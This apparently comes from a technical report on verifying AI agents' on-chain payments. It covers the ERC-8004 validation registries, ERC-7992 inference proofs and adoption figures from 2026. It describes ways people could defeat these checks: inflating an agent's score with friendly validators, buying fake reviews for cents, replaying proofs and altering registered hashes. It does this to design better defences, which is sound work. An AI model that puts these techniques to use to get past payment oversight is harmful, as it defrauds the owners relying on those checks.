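The expected-loss rule should therefore apply to the total value that depends on one decision. If one order leads to ten payments of $10,000, each payment is below the $55,600 break-even point, but a single $5 check of the order covers all $100,000 and is worth its cost. A contract can't detect the decision, but it can require a check once the running total for a payee or an account passes the threshold.

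Running totals fail if an attacker can open new accounts, so they have to cover everything one owner controls. That is easy for a firm with a single smart account but harder on an open network, where one person can pose as many customers.

### How a contract learns about a check

Most of these checks happen outside the blockchain, and a contract needs some record of the result before it releases money. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard with three registries. One gives agents an identity, another collects customers' feedback, and the third records *validations*, which are checks of an agent's work. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, describes how a validation works:

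1. The agent's owner or operator names a validator and posts a request with a link to the evidence, including the input and output, and usually a hash of it.
2. The validator examines the evidence by whatever method it uses, such as re-running the model or checking a proof.
3. It posts a response from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean failed and 100 passed, and may add a link to its own evidence and a short label.
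4. The registry stores the response, the label, the time of the last update and the identities of the agent and the validator. Any contract can read them.

A re-run repeats the model's mistakes, so a validator that uses this method can truthfully post 100 for the 800-dollar payment to Ash even if the payment is wrong. It is therefore a mistake to write a contract that treats a score of 100 as meaning that the payment is right.

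The agent's side also picks the validator. The registry can return the average score across all of an agent's validations, so an owner could inflate it by setting up ten friendly validators that each post 100. If an independent validator then posts 0, the average is still about 91. Contracts should therefore name the validators they accept. The standard doesn't cover rewards or penalties for validators, so a bad validator loses money only if some other protocol penalizes it.

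A validator can also respond more than once to the same request, so in an optimistic check it can post a provisional result first and a final one when the challenge window closes. A contract that pays on the first response can't take the money back if the second is a 0.

Escrow is an obvious use for such records, but a participant in the forum thread *ERC-8004* pointed out that payment conditions in an early version of the proposal could depend only on a few fields, such as the validator's identity and the numerical response. To release money only when the amount matches the invoice, a developer would need a special validator contract that checks for the match.

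### A common format for proofs of inference

*ERC-7992* (Aryaethn, 2025) proposes an interface for cryptographic proofs of inference. A registry assigns each model a number and stores hashes of its weights, its circuit (the computation in the form the proof system uses) and the key for checking proofs. A contract then submits the model's number, a commitment to the input, the output and the proof. If anything doesn't match, the call fails and cancels the transaction.

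The draft warns developers about two ways to misuse a valid proof. If the input contains no unique number, someone could submit the same proof twice and trigger two payments. A model's owner may also be able to change the registered hashes, so a contract should store the hashes it expects as well as the model's number.

The sample code replaces the actual check with a placeholder that accepts every proof. That is normal in an example, but a developer who copied the code unchanged would have a contract that reports any output as verified.

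The interface covers only zero-knowledge proofs. The forum proposal *[Draft ERC] Universal AI Inference Verification Registry* lists the methods it leaves out, including attestations and optimistic checks. It also notes that ERC-8183, a standard for agents' commerce, lets an evaluator check a proof before releasing a payment but doesn't define how. A newer proposal, *ERC-8274*, is meant to fill such gaps with a common interface for checking proofs. Participants in its forum thread report that it has been used to settle one bounty.

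### Use by late 2026

ERC-7992 is still a draft. ERC-8004 was also a draft in July 2026, according to 0G Labs (2026), a company that deployed two of that standard's registries on its own chain. Draft status alone is weak evidence about whether a standard is in use, since Xia and colleagues note that developers have already deployed many drafts.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the use of the ERC-8004 standard on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a chain that settles on Ethereum. From the standard's launch in January to 13 May 2026, people registered more than 170,000 agents on the three chains. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service, which is about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. The validation registry, the part of the standard that records checks,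 had no confirmed deployment on any of the three main networks.

The feedback registry was in use, but its reviews were easy to fake. A false review cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as members of groups of accounts that act together. Without the flagged reviewers' feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left. If a risk score relied on such ratings, an attacker could pay a few cents for fake reviews and face weaker checks.

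林 (2026), in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*, reports that the Pocket Network Foundation and its partners submitted ERC-8294 in June 2026. The proposal would let a contract require several validators from a minimum number of separate operators. This would make it harder for an owner to supply all the validators, although separate operators may still run the same model and make the same mistakes. In October, Ethereum's repository accepted two more drafts for agents, one on group decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*.

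### Recording the request and the decision

A validation record doesn't contain the owner's request in a form that a contract can compare with the payment. Algithami proposes two formats that could help. A *Transaction Intent Schema* would state the goal of a transaction in a standard, unambiguous form, and a *Policy Decision Record* would show how a policy was applied so others could verify it. Both are on a research roadmap and are not yet numbered standards.

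For Ash's invoice, the schema might name Ash's address, 80 USDC, a deadline of Friday and a maximum fee. The decision record might contain a hash of the policy, the rules that applied and the result, "allow". If the transaction sends 800 USDC, ordinary code can detect the mismatch. This works only if the amount in the schema comes from the owner or the signed invoice, not from the model that misread the invoice.

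In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one participant sorts the existing and proposed records by the question each one settles. The last column below adds what remains open:

| Record | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the input | Which data reached the model | Whether the data is true and complete |
| Agent's wallet | Which wallet belongs to the registered agent | Whether an intruder has the key |
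| Authorization | Who allowed what, and within which limits | Whether this payment is the one the owner wanted |
| Proof check | Whether a proof is valid | Whether the output is correct |
| Validation | Which check someone requested and what the validator replied | Whether the validator did the work, and whether its method could have found the error |

None of these records shows that a person looked at the payment. Merlini Ferrão (2026), in *ERC-8004*, treats human approval of tools that create transactions as a separate safety boundary and asks whether the standard should cover it. Even if it did, a recorded approval would show only that someone approved the payment, not that they looked at it first.
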